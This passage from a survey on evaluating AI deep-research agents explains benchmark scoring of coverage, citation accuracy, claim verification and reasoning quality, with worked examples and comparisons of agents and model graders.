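The tree allows Huang and colleagues to score two kinds of coverage. Breadth measures how well a report covers the ten main branches, each with equal weight. Depth measures how far the report follows chains of related facts, with more weight on the chains it develops best. If a report skips a fact in the middle of a chain, it gets less credit for the facts beyond it. The overall score for a question is the geometric mean of the two:

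overall coverage = √(breadth × depth)

A report with a breadth of 20% and a depth of 80% scores √(0.20 × 0.80), or 40%. The ordinary average would be 50%, so the formula gives a lower score when either breadth or depth is much weaker than the other. Huang and colleagues calculate this score for each question and then average over the questions.

Claude Opus 5 came first of 16 agents with 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 with 51.0% and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research with 49.5%. Grok scored higher than o3 on breadth (49.1% to 45.8%), while o3 scored slightly higher on depth (54.3% to 53.7%).

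Using the tree structure seems to bring the scores closer to experts' judgments. Three experts rated 72 reports, and Huang and colleagues compared their ratings with the benchmark's ranking of the reports on each question. The overall score had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the experts' ratings, while a simple count of criteria met had 0.60. The reports came from only six agents and 12 questions, so the exact values are uncertain.

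The model that built the benchmark is related to the one that came first on it. To check for bias, Huang and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.6, build new trees, questions and criteria from the same starting articles, and compared four agents on ten cases. Claude Opus 5 still had the highest average, but its lead over Grok fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. Claude's advantage therefore probably doesn't depend entirely on which model wrote the criteria, but ten cases are too few to show how much of it does.

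Using Wikipedia can also favor agents that search it. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% when it searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The two setups also used different research procedures, which could explain some or all of the gap.

A link between two articles is also weak evidence that a report needs to mention the connection. A chain that begins with electric buses could pass through lithium-ion batteries and cobalt to the history of a mining region. A council choosing buses could do without most of that chain, but a report that left it out would score lower on coverage. *DRBench Pro* is therefore better for measuring how thoroughly an agent explores a subject than for deciding which report a reader should use.

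### Learning criteria from readers' choices

Another approach is to train a model on people's preferences between reports so that it can write grading criteria for each new question. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on experts' comparisons of 5,651 pairs of reports. On new pairs, grading with the model's criteria favored the experts' choice 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for criteria written by GPT-5 and 48.8% for a general set of criteria. Two experts chose the same report only 71.4% of the time, so disagreement among experts probably explains much of the remaining error.

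## Checking claims and citations

A criterion such as "gives the winter range of the buses" specifies what a grader should look for. But a grader that has only the report and the rubric often cannot tell whether the figure is right, and it may reward the appearance of evidence. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) describes a report that had no references but contained precise-looking figures, such as a "60.82% power reduction". Gemini, acting as the grader, acknowledged that the report's citations might be fictional but still gave the report credit for being specific.

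Evaluators therefore check claims separately, in up to five steps:

1. Split the report into claims.
2. Pair each claim with the sources cited for it.
3. Fetch those sources.
4. Judge whether they support the claim.
5. Check whether the claim is true, using other sources as well.

Many benchmarks stop after the fourth step. Each step can also introduce errors, which then look like errors in the report.

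### Splitting the report into claims

A sentence often contains several claims. "Electric buses run for 150 miles in freezing weather and repay their extra price in 9 years" contains two, and a source might support only one of them. Evaluators therefore have a model rewrite the report as a list of statements that make sense alone. *DeepResearchGym* (2025), for example, has the model restate each claim as a short, complete sentence and list the web addresses that support it. The list of addresses is left empty if the report gives no source for the claim.

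The model can change a claim by shortening it. Suppose a report says a bus repays its extra price in 9 years if the city already owns chargers. If the model drops that condition, the evaluator will check a claim the report never made.

In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues compared the claims that language models identified with those that human experts identified. The experts found an average of 7.2 claims per paragraph, while GPT-5-mini, the model they adopted, found 5.2. GPT-5-mini's claims still covered 90.7% of the content of the experts' claims, so it probably combined claims more often than it missed them. GPT-5.2 covered up to 96.3%, but cost more than ten times as much.

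The model must also identify which statements need checking. A sentence such as "the next section compares costs" needs no evidence. When GPT-5-mini classified statements as checkable or not, its F1 against the experts' classifications was 79%. Any checkable statement it misses never reaches the later steps.

### Finding the source of an uncited claim

*DeepResearchEval* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for research reports check only statements that have a citation. An agent could then raise its score by leaving citations off its weakest claims. But a statement without a citation may still have a source, because writers seldom repeat a citation after every sentence.

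*DEER* deals with this by sorting claims into six types, according to where their support comes from. Han, Kim and colleagues illustrate four of the types with a report on solar cells:

| Claim | Where its source appears | What *DEER* does |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory cells have exceeded 45% efficiency | In the same sentence | Checks the claim against that source |
| Layers of different semiconductors explain the increase | Earlier in the paragraph | Checks the claim against the earlier source |
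| Higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need | In the previous paragraph | Checks the claim against the earlier source |
| The new panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane | Nowhere | Does not check the claim against evidence |

The other two types cover statements with nothing to check outside the report, such as descriptions of its structure.

To find an earlier source, a model identifies the previous sentences that a sentence depends on. If C(s) is the set of sources cited in sentence s, the sources to check are

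V(s) = C(s) combined with C(k) for every earlier sentence k that s depends on

When a claim inherits a source from another sentence, *DEER* counts the claim as supported only if the source's content supports it. Linking a claim to the wrong sentence should therefore rarely make it look sound. Missing a link is more harmful, because a well-supported claim can then appear to have no source.

*DEER* checks three of the four claims but not the hurricane claim, which readers have the most reason to doubt. It checks uncited claims when it can trace them to the report's own sources, but it does not search the web for evidence about the rest.

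Checking claims can reverse a ranking based only on the quality of the analysis. In *DEER*, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning but no web search scored 6.2 out of 10 for analytical soundness, while OpenAI's deep research agent scored 5.3. For information integrity, which depends on the claim checks, GPT-5.2 scored 2.1 and the agent scored 7.0.

### Fetching pages and judging support

A cited page may be behind a paywall, block automated visitors or no longer exist. None of these problems shows that the claim is wrong. *CompareDR* (2026) therefore tells graders not to count a failure to obtain a page as a contradiction, and gives them a separate verdict for insufficient material.

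If the page opens, the grader still has to find the relevant passage. *PROBE* (2026) used 12,000 cases to test models on the separate steps of detecting unsupported content and found that they struggled mainly with finding the evidence. Evaluators can make this harder by shortening pages to save money. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a small model summarizes each page before the grader sees it, so a claim could fail because the summary left out a figure.

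Han, Kim and colleagues measured this trade-off. When they gave the grader full pages, its verdicts had an F1 of 91.6% against the experts'. Giving it only the passages that seemed relevant cut the cost by nearly three quarters and lowered the F1 to 87.3%. Both versions checked claims citing the same page in batches of up to 20. With full pages, batching was cheaper and more accurate than checking claims one at a time.

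Partial support is harder to handle. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) uses three verdicts (full, partial and no support) and judges each cited source separately. This can underrate claims that combine sources. "The buses will wear out before they repay their extra price" needs one source for the 14-year payback and another for the 12-year lifetime, and each source alone supports only part of it. *CompareDR* allows several sources to support a claim jointly, as long as the grader does not supply a missing premise.

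A claim can also match its source's words and still mislead, as the manufacturer's 9-year payback estimate does if a report omits that it leaves out chargers. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) has a five-point scale for such cases, based on how much repair the claim needs:

| Score | Repair needed | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Details that do not affect the conclusion |
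| 2 | Add a detail | Minor conditions or exceptions |
| 3 | Revise | An important condition, though the conclusion holds once it is added |
| 4 | Recast | A decisive limitation or substantial contrary evidence |
| 5 | Replace | So much that adding qualifications cannot rescue the conclusion |

For a city without chargers, the payback claim would probably score 4. A yes-or-no check could easily pass it.

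Automatic checkers also miss small changes to numbers. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted and found 5 that were wrong, though none was an outright invention. One error, which appeared in two answers, gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The researchers estimate that about 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% range of 0.7% to 6.7%.

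A second model's verdicts helped locate these errors. When the second model disputed an accepted claim, the claim was wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% in a random sample. These rates match 3 errors in 11 claims and 2 in 89, so the first is very uncertain. Still, an evaluator with little time to check claims by hand should probably start with those on which models disagree. The claims came from answers based on medical guidelines, and checking a report against many web pages is likely to be harder.

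Human verdicts can be wrong too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists report claims with known answers. Working without assistance, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the claims correctly.

### Calculating the citation scores

Suppose a report contains 40 claims that need evidence. The agent cites sources for 30 of them, and those sources fully support 24. Three measures follow:

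attribution = claims with a citation / all claims = 30 / 40 = 75%

faithfulness = supported claims / claims with a citation = 24 / 30 = 80%

citation recall = supported claims / all claims = 24 / 40 = 60%

If each of the 30 claims has exactly one citation, citation precision is also 80%. *DREAM* combines attribution and faithfulness into a single score, called citation integrity, by taking their harmonic mean:

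citation integrity = 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 77%

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so an agent cannot score well by citing just one claim perfectly or by attaching a useless citation to every claim. The share of claims with support is citation recall, which equals attribution multiplied by faithfulness. It is 60%, lower than the harmonic mean of 77%.

The rules for claims that can't be verified or are only partly supported can change these scores considerably. Suppose three of the six unsupported claims cite pages that would not open, and the other three have partial support. *DREAM* excludes claims it cannot verify from the faithfulness score and gives half credit for partial support, so faithfulness becomes (24 + 1.5) / 27, or 94%. A stricter evaluator that counted all six as unsupported would report 24 / 30, or 80%.

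Now suppose that five of the 24 supported claims rest on outdated sources, such as an old price list for buses. If those five claims are no longer true, factual accuracy is at most 35/40, or 88%, but citation recall stays at 60% and citation integrity at 77% because the claims still match their sources.

### What FACT counts

*DeepResearch Bench* tests citations with FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness), separately from its RACE scores for report quality. In FACT, a model extracts each statement together with the web address cited for it. If several statements cite the same page for the same fact, the model keeps only one, so this repetition doesn't raise an agent's score. A program then fetches the page, and the model decides whether its text supports the statement, yes or no.

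Du and colleagues calculate two measures from these verdicts. Citation accuracy is the share of statement–page pairs in which the page supports the statement. Effective citations are the average number of supported pairs per task. In the 40-claim example, if each cited claim has one source and there are no duplicates, the report has 24 effective citations and a citation accuracy of 80%. The ten uncited claims don't affect either measure.

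These were some of the results in 2025:

| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 9.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

Citation accuracy and the number of effective citations have to be read together. Claude had the highest accuracy of all 16 systems tested but gave readers few supported facts. Gemini gave more than three times as many supported facts as Perplexity, but also many more unsupported ones. Dividing effective citations by accuracy suggests that a typical Gemini report had about 137 pairs, 25 of them unsupported, while a Perplexity report had about 35 pairs, 3 of them unsupported. These figures are rough because the published ones are averages over tasks. FACT also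 counts a trivial fact the same as one that decides the question.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit et al., 2026) reports citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across the systems it audited. Its questions and methods differ from FACT's, so the lower range does not show that citations have become worse.

### Why a grader may need to search

*DREAM*, from February 2026, asks which aspects of a report existing benchmarks measure. Its developers, most of them at Amazon Web Services, used language models to extract 48 criteria from four benchmarks and group them by meaning. The result was a classification with four parts:

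- Presentation quality: whether the writing is clear and well organized.
- Task compliance: whether the report covers what the question requires.
- Analytical depth: whether the reasoning is sound and goes beyond collecting facts.
- Source quality: whether the cited sources support the claims, and whether the claims are true.

The developers found that benchmarks covered presentation and task compliance extensively but mostly judged source quality only by whether a citation matches its claim. They attribute this to the graders' limited abilities. A model without web access cannot detect from the report alone that a legal deadline moved last month. They therefore propose "capability parity", the principle that a grader should have abilities similar to those of the agent it grades, including search.

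In *DREAM*, an agent with web search first researches the question, without reference to any particular report. It then writes yes-or-no questions about essential facts to measure what *DREAM* calls key-information coverage. It also writes questions that probe the report's reasoning, with a plan for checking each answer against outside sources. Four other measures are the same for every task: writing quality, citation integrity, the reputation of the cited websites, and factuality.

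To measure factuality, a model selects the 30 most important claims and writes neutral search queries for each. For a claim that inflation dropped to 2%, a neutral query would be "current inflation rate". A query containing the 2% would tend to find pages that agree with the claim. The model then extracts passages that support the claim and passages that contradict it, and gives a verdict. The score is

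factuality = (supported + 0.5 × partly supported) / (supported + partly supported + contradicted)

For example, if a search supports 18 claims, partly supports 4, contradicts 3 and leaves the other 5 unsettled, the score is (18 + 2) / 25, or 80%. The five unsettled claims do not count, so an agent loses no marks for claims that are hard to check.

Human annotators' ratings support letting the grading agent search. The annotators rated how easily someone could verify the agent's criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1. Criteria about essential facts scored 0.75 when the agent wrote them from memory and 0.91 when it could search. Criteria about reasoning rose from 0.67 to 0.80.

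But a grader that searches the same web as the research agent can find the same misleading page and confirm the agent's mistake. The developers acknowledge that search results can bias the verdicts and that this kind of grading takes more time and money.

The two halves of source quality can rank agents in opposite ways. The developers tested three open agents on questions from three benchmarks:

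| Agent | Citation integrity | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 4.8 | 58.2 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.0 | 55.1 |

LangChain's agent had the best citations, but its checkable claims were the least accurate. The other two rarely cited anything, so a reader would have trouble checking their reports.

### Tests with outdated and false content

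The developers also tested whether *DREAM* detects faults they had introduced themselves. To compare current and outdated reports, they had the same agent answer 20 questions on fast-changing subjects, including the one about TikTok. The agent answered each question three times, with knowledge ending in December 2025, January 2025 and January 2024. For the older versions, the developers filtered out search results published after the cutoff.

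| Average score | December 2025 | January 2025 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, comprehensiveness | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| RACE, insight | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |
| *DREAM*, key-information coverage | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |

The RACE formula pushes scores close together, but that cannot explain why comprehensiveness scores did not fall for reports almost a year out of date. When the agent's knowledge ended in January 2025, before the election of Leo XIV, its comprehensiveness score on a question about the current pope rose from 48.3 to 53.8, while its *DREAM* score fell from 64 to 0.

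*DREAM* also had exceptions. On the supply of GLP-1 drugs, used for diabetes and weight loss, the January 2025 version scored 82.8 and the current one 73.7. The agent wrote its questions from current web pages, so outdated reports were almost certain to miss many of the answers. The test therefore does not show that key-information coverage is a better measure for reports on slow-changing subjects.

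Another test used ten pairs of full reports based on the same source material. One report in each pair had sound reasoning, and the other contained deliberate flaws such as circular arguments and selective evidence. The flaws lowered *DREAM*'s reasoning score by about 40% and the RACE score by about 9%, and several flawed reports scored higher than the sound ones under RACE. The gap between the two drops is smaller than it looks, because for a report that starts level with its reference, a 9% drop in the RACE score means a drop of about 17% in the report's underlying total.

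The test of false claims used 15 pairs of isolated claims, one true and one false, instead of reports. The developers gave every claim a web page that supported it, then replaced a growing share of the true claims with false ones. FACT's citation accuracy stayed near 100% because it measures whether pages support the claims that cite them, and every page did. *DREAM*'s factuality score fell almost in proportion to the share of false claims.

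This is good evidence that checking citations cannot replace checking facts, but it is weaker evidence of how well *DREAM* would check a real report. Many of the false claims were famous myths, such as the staged moon landing, which many web pages debunk. No such pages exist for a wrong charger price in a report on buses. The pairs are also not always exact opposites. In one pair, the false claim is that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity, and the true claim is that illicit activity is less than 1% of total cryptocurrency transaction volume. These claims differ in both what they measure (number of transactions or volume) and which currencies they cover.

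A grader can catch many false claims without a new search if the rubric already contains the right facts. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) tested this with 750 reports, replacing three to five facts in each, such as names and dates, with plausible errors. A model then graded both versions. The original scored higher in 86.8% of pairs when the criteria were written from the question alone, and in 93.9% when they were based on collected evidence. Evaluators normally have no correct copy to compare against, though, and noticing errors in a single report is harder than ranking two versions of it.

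When the criteria do not mention the altered fact, the grader has to rely on what it already knows. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) studies this problem in short medical answers, using 380 pairs in which a rubric had given the same score to the original answer and a version with an added error. The researchers then gave the same grading model web search, so that it could check each claim against evidence instead of its memory. Because they selected only ties, their sample does not show how often rubrics miss an error.

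### Errors that enter during writing

Claim checks can also show developers which part of an agent to repair. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) introduced ClaimProbe, which compares each claim in a report with the evidence the agent retrieved. It measures hallucination (content that the evidence does not support), misattribution (claims credited to the wrong source), the condition of the citations, and how many of the necessary facts reached the report. Wu found that strong agents could omit key evidence and misattribute claims while their rubric scores stayed stable.

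Wu then replaced only the part of the agent that writes the report. The new part, ClaimWriter, extracts facts from the sources and assigns them to an outline based on the question. It then drafts each section from claims still linked to their sources. In tests with three existing agent designs, ClaimWriter reduced hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 and increased the recall of necessary facts by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Overall report quality stayed largely the same.

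Because only the writing step of each agent changed, that step must have caused much of the original hallucination. A developer who tried to fix those errors by improving the search would have been working on the wrong part. But the reduction factors do not show how many errors remained. A reduction by a factor of 2.6 could mean a fall from 26% of claims to 10%, or from 2.6% to 1%. Wu designed both the writer and the check, so a test with an independent check would be more convincing.

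*EviReport* obtained a similar result with a similar method. It extracts verifiable facts, writes only from those facts and searches again when it finds a gap. On eight topics based on reports full of statistics, its factual accuracy was 8.9 points higher than the comparison systems', and it covered 2.16 times as many facts.

Developers can also look for the step that introduced an error, without replacing any part of the agent. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare sentences from the finished report with the material the writing agent received: a plan, research notes from other agents and a list of verified sources. If the notes give a bus's winter range as 150 miles and the report says 250, the writing agent introduced the error. If the notes already say 250, the developer has to look at an earlier step.

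## Scoring synthesis and reasoning

Checking claims one at a time cannot show whether a report combines them well. In ResearchRubrics, synthesis and implicit requirements together accounted for about half of the criteria that agents failed. But "synthesizes the sources well" is too vague a criterion, because two graders can agree on every fact in a report and still disagree about whether the report meets it.

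### What a grader can look for

Synthesis adds something that no single source states. A grader can look for five parts of it:

| Part of synthesis | What the grader looks for | In the bus report |
|---|---|---|
| Like-for-like comparison | The figures measure the same thing on the same basis | Running costs include maintenance for both kinds of bus |
| Reconciled conflict | The report explains why sources disagree and which one applies | The payback estimates differ because one leaves out chargers |
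| Supported conclusion | A reader can get from the evidence to the conclusion without adding a step | Payback takes 14 years and a bus lasts 12, so the city will not save money |
| Conditions and uncertainty | The report states when its conclusion holds and what could change it | The advice applies to routes of less than 130 miles a day |
| Judgment of importance | Whatever affects the decision most gets the most weight | The cost of chargers comes before noise |

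These two passages compare running costs (the figures are invented):

> **This example fails.** Electric buses are far cheaper to run. One study puts the electricity for an electric bus at $0.40 a mile, and another puts the running costs of a diesel bus at $1.50 a mile.

> **This example passes.** Electric buses are cheaper to run than diesel buses. Electricity costs $0.40 a mile and maintenance $0.60, for a total of $1.00, compared with $1.50 for diesel fuel and maintenance.

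Both figures in the failing passage can be correct and properly cited. But the passage compares electricity alone with fuel plus maintenance, so the saving appears to be $1.10 a mile instead of $0.50. An attentive grader could suspect the mismatch from the wording. If the passage had called both figures "running costs", the grader would have to open the sources to notice it.

The next two passages deal with conflicting sources:

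> **Fails.** Estimates of how long an electric bus takes to repay its extra price range from 9 to 14 years. The council can expect about 11.5 years, slightly less than the 12 years a bus lasts.

> **This passage passes.** A manufacturer estimates that an electric bus repays its extra price in 9 years, and a transit agency estimates 14. The manufacturer left out the cost of chargers. The city owns no chargers, so it should plan on 14 years, which is longer than a bus lasts.

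Averaging the estimates may seem fair, but it reverses the conclusion, and the council would expect to save money.

Importance is harder to grade because it requires judgment. A grader can easily see that a report discusses noise before cost, but has to decide whether that order is wrong for this council.

### Three levels of logic

Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, define a report's logical quality as how well a reader can trace, understand and verify its analysis. They leave outside fact-checking to other tests and divide logical quality into three levels, with eight dimensions in all:

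- Macro-logic concerns the whole report. It should answer the question clearly, every section should contribute to that answer, and no part should contradict another.
- Expositional logic concerns the path from one passage to the next. The writer should introduce concepts before relying on them and connect each step to the one before.
- Structural logic concerns the argument. The report should give enough relevant evidence, explain why that evidence supports the conclusion, and state limits and counterarguments.

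One report that failed on macro-logic divided Chinese households into nine social groups, and the shares of eight of them, leaving out the richest, added up to 106%. Three groups had 1%, 10% and 45% of all households. A fourth had 80 million households, which is 25% by the report's own figures, and the poorest four had 25% between them.

A report on laboratory devices that break open cells failed on structural logic. It said that growth in the biomedical industry had increased demand for the devices, but did not explain which kinds of laboratory work were growing or why they would need more of the devices.

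To build the benchmark, Zhao and colleagues took questions from existing research benchmarks and from the question-and-answer sites Quora and Zhihu. Four models wrote reports using web pages retrieved for each question. For each pair of reports, Claude 4.5 Sonnet turned the dimensions into specific instructions, with a question to ask, passages to inspect, and examples of good and bad writing. Three trained experts checked that the instructions were usable, then applied them to compare 1,572 pairs on each dimension and overall. The majority decided each label.

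Experts agreed much more about which report was better when they had this guidance. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for three or more graders. It was 0.37 with no rubric, 0.67 with general definitions of the eight dimensions, and 0.71 with the specific instructions. Most of the gain therefore came from giving experts the same definitions. The further gain from the specific instructions could be partly because Claude had pointed all three experts to the same passages, which would make them agree more without making them more accurate.

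With the specific instructions, agreement was 0.78 on evidence, 0.74 on limits and counterarguments, and 0.73 on whether the report explained why its evidence supported its conclusions. It was only 0.42 on internal contradictions, perhaps because contradicting sentences can be many pages apart.

Zhao and colleagues also tested 16 general-purpose models as graders. A model got credit for a pair of reports only if it chose the experts' winner in both orders of presentation. Scores ranged from 34% to 74%, and a model could do well on one set of questions and badly on another. GPT-4.1 scored 71% on questions from Zhihu but 34% on those from Quora.

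The researchers then trained a smaller model, LogicJudge, on pairs where three leading models had all chosen the same winner. It scored 73% to 75% on all three sets. On the set from research benchmarks, it beat the best general-purpose model by only one pair out of 102, so its main advantage is consistency across different kinds of question.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues planted a flaw in one report from each of 300 cases and checked whether graders preferred the flawed version. DeepSeek-V3 was the easiest to fool, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were much harder to fool. OpenAI's o3 was unusually likely to prefer reports that left out the link between evidence and conclusion, or between neighboring passages. The researchers suggest that o3 supplied the missing reasoning itself, which can give a report credit for an argument it never makes. These graders date from 2025 or earlier, so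 newer ones may do better.

### Traps in consulting tasks

An evaluator can also design a task so that poor reasoning leads to a wrong answer, which is easier to detect than a poor argument. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) uses this approach for 70 management consulting tasks. Each task includes two to four files with realistic problems, such as inconsistent units or a footnote that contradicts the main text.

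In one task, a fashion company has to ship 4,500 containers from Shenzhen to Rotterdam. A fixed contract costs $2,200 per container. The spot market, where prices change from day to day, costs $1,100 per container plus fuel, at 1.8 tons each. A policy file gives a fuel price of $400 a ton, but only as a placeholder, and requires the agent to look up the current price. The costs are:

fixed contract = 4,500 × $2,200 = $9.90 million

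spot market at $400 a ton = 4,500 × ($1,100 + 1.8 × $400) = $8.19 million

spot market at $620 a ton = 4,500 × ($1,100 + 1.8 × $620) = $9.97 million

An agent that uses the placeholder will recommend the spot market, and one that finds a price of $620 will recommend the fixed contract. Asthana and colleagues report that agents treated the placeholder as real.

However, the answer key could mark an agent wrong even if it followed the policy perfectly. The two options cost the same at about $611 a ton, and Asthana and colleagues put the mid-2026 price at around $600 to $650. At $600, the spot market would be $90,000 cheaper. It would be safer to calculate the right decision from the price the agent cites.

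Another task tests whether agents compare like with like. Calls at a telephone company's call center take 6.8 minutes on average, and one file gives 5.5 minutes for the best companies. A footnote elsewhere says that the 5.5 excludes training, coaching and complex calls, and that the comparable figure is 6.2. The real gap is 0.6 minutes, not 1.3. But the task also requires agents to end with a prewritten sentence that names the top priority, so it is a poor test of whether they can judge what matters most.

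An expert marked each response on about 15 pass-or-fail checks, which are specific enough to automate, and rated it from 0 to 3 on five criteria. These were data integrity, analytical rigor, relevance, execution and format. The two parts count equally:

combined score = 0.5 × percentage of checks passed + 0.5 × (average rating / 3) × 100

The combined score drops to 0 if any criterion is rated 0. To be acceptable, a response must pass at least 80% of its checks, average at least 2.5 on the criteria and have no criterion rated 0. For example, a response that passes 12 of 15 checks and averages 2.4 has a combined score of 80 but is not acceptable, because its average is below 2.5.

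| Agent | Checks passed | Average rating | Analytical rigor | Combined score | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research | 60.2% | 1.89 | 1.73 | 61.4 | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 58.2% | 1.68 | 1.77 | 52.6 | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.6% | 1.55 | 1.57 | 38.5 | 12.9% |

The acceptance rates correspond to 11, 9 and 9 responses out of 70, which are too close to distinguish the agents. The combined scores differ more, but without the rule about zeros, o3's lead over Claude shrinks from 22.9 points to 11.3. Claude got a zero for data integrity on 22 tasks, often for invented figures. On analytical rigor, the criterion closest to synthesis, Gemini was slightly ahead of o3, and all three agents were within 0.2 points of each other. A buyer who read the combined score as a measure of reasoning would overestimate the differences between the agents.

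Poor reasoning seldom appeared without other faults. Twelve responses passed at least 80% of their checks but scored below 2 on exactly one criterion, and that criterion was never analytical rigor. On tasks with a definite answer, the checks may therefore catch much of the bad reasoning. However, the same expert marked both the checks and the criteria, so the two sets of marks are not independent. A second expert reviewed the marks but did not regrade the responses, so agreement between experts is unknown.

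OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes a similar design for biology, in which an agent must estimate one quantity from a messy dataset. The agent has to decide what the data can support and when to change its analysis, and a grader can check the estimate. Such tasks can test judgment only where good judgment leads to a known answer. The council's choice of buses has no such answer because it depends partly on how much the council values quieter streets.

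### Scoring the answer and the evidence separately

A wrong answer can come with well-cited evidence, and a right one with no evidence at all. Shao and colleagues therefore scored these separately in GeneticDiseasesQA, a test in the DR Tulu paper. It has 47 questions about 24 disease-causing gene variants, based on information that experts had collected to decide which variants might be treatable with a type of gene therapy. Two experts had agreed on each answer. GPT-4.1 graded the responses on four measures:

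- Final answer is the share of the expected facts, between one and three per question, that the response contains.
- Evidence quality is whether the cited statements include the kind of evidence requested, such as experiments on patients' cells.
- Evidence support is the share of cited statements that are consistent with their sources.
- Evidence synthesis is whether at least one statement relates several sources to each other, for example by explaining that they conflict.

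The systems ranked differently depending on the measure. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro led on the final answer, but the much smaller DR Tulu was competitive with them on the evidence measures. A doctor who wants to check the reasoning might therefore choose a different system than a doctor who only wants the answer. Small differences in score mean little because each question is worth about two percentage points.

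Shao and colleagues give an example of a DR Tulu response that met the synthesis criterion. Asked how a variant of the gene CACNA1A causes disease, DR Tulu answered that the variant most likely makes a protein overactive. It added that it had found no direct measurements of this variant, so it could not rule out other mechanisms, and it listed experiments that could settle the question. The response also states its uncertainty well, a quality that none of the four measures scores directly.

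The synthesis measure is lenient. A long report could pass with one sentence noting that two studies agree, even if it ignored a conflict that changed the answer. The instructions for checking claims are also lenient when only a source's title is available, since the grader is told to accept the claim if the title suggests that the source is relevant.

### Why graders agree on content but not on flaws

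*RubricAtlas* contains the largest of these comparisons between model graders. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna check the same financial reports for specific required content and for violations of ten general rules of sound argument. The two graders agreed well on content, with a kappa of 0.71 across 81,469 decisions, but much less on the ten rules, where the median kappa was 0.16 and the highest was 0.29.

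These are six of the rules, with the number of times each grader found a violation among 9,196 answers to analytical questions:

| Rule | DeepSeek | GPT | Both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reader can check the key calculations | 3,030 | 1,194 | 898 | 0.29 |
| Comparisons use consistent measures and baselines | 2,481 | 1,896 | 875 | 0.22 |
| The evidence supports the conclusion's scope and certainty | 1,138 | 711 | 271 | 0.22 |
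| The argument includes the necessary steps | 851 | 638 | 125 | 0.10 |
| The report deals with important conflicts and uncertainties | 706 | 193 | 41 | 0.06 |
| The sources are suitable for the claims | 341 | 25 | 8 | 0.04 |

Several of these rules closely match the parts of synthesis that readers care about, so the low agreement is a serious problem. Wang and colleagues suggest several explanations but did not test them separately.

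One explanation for the disagreement is that the graders apply different thresholds, because a word such as "overstated" doesn't specify how much is too much. If that were the only problem, DeepSeek, which flagged more violations, should have flagged nearly all of those that GPT flagged. It flagged 75% of them for calculations, so a difference in strictness could explain much of the disagreement there. For conflicts and uncertainties, it flagged only 21%, and the graders mostly flagged different answers.

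Kappa also falls when violations are rare, because two graders will agree on most answers by chance, and a few disagreements can then bring kappa close to zero. When judging whether sources were suitable, the graders gave the same verdict for 96% of answers, but kappa was 0.04.

However, rarity cannot be the whole explanation. The content criteria include specific disqualifying faults, such as using an industry average in place of named competitors. The graders found these faults in only about 1% of cases, less often than violations of most of the general rules, yet kappa was 0.39. This suggests that naming the exact fault helps graders agree.

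The form of the task may also matter. When scoring content, a grader answers yes or no about one stated requirement at a time, but when applying the rules, it has to search a passage for any of ten kinds of flaw and can overlook one it would have recognized if asked directly. DeepSeek also used a lower reasoning setting for the rules than for content, while GPT used a high setting for both. Neither grader could search the web, which made it harder to judge the facts or the sources.

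Vague wording and the need to search for flaws seem the most likely main causes, since the disqualifying faults have neither problem. Zhao and colleagues' experts also agreed much more once they had definitions. To separate the two causes, an evaluator could keep the models and their settings the same, then rewrite a general rule as specific yes-or-no questions in some tests and only clarify its wording in others.

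The general rules may still be somewhat useful for comparing systems. On conflicts and uncertainties, the graders ranked the ten agents similarly (Kendall's tau of 0.69), even though kappa was 0.06. But both graders may object more often to agents that write more. If so, the similar rankings would not show that the graders had found real flaws.

### Where an expert is still needed

Model graders can check consistently whether a report contains a particular piece of synthesis if the criterion describes it exactly. For the bus report, a grader can answer yes or no to "compares the running costs of electric and diesel buses, with maintenance included for both," while "compares running costs fairly" leaves too much to the grader's judgment. An expert can write similarly exact criteria for a known conflict, by requiring the report to use the payback estimate that includes chargers, or for a known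 condition, by requiring it to limit its advice to shorter routes. *DREAM*'s questions about a report's reasoning follow a similar principle.

Passing such a criterion does not guarantee sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that a comparison can include every required figure and still use unsuitable companies. Graders are also less reliable when they choose between two reports on the strength of their arguments. In *ReportLogic*, even the best graders agreed with the experts on only about three-quarters of pairs. That may be enough to compare averages over many reports, but it is risky for a single decision.

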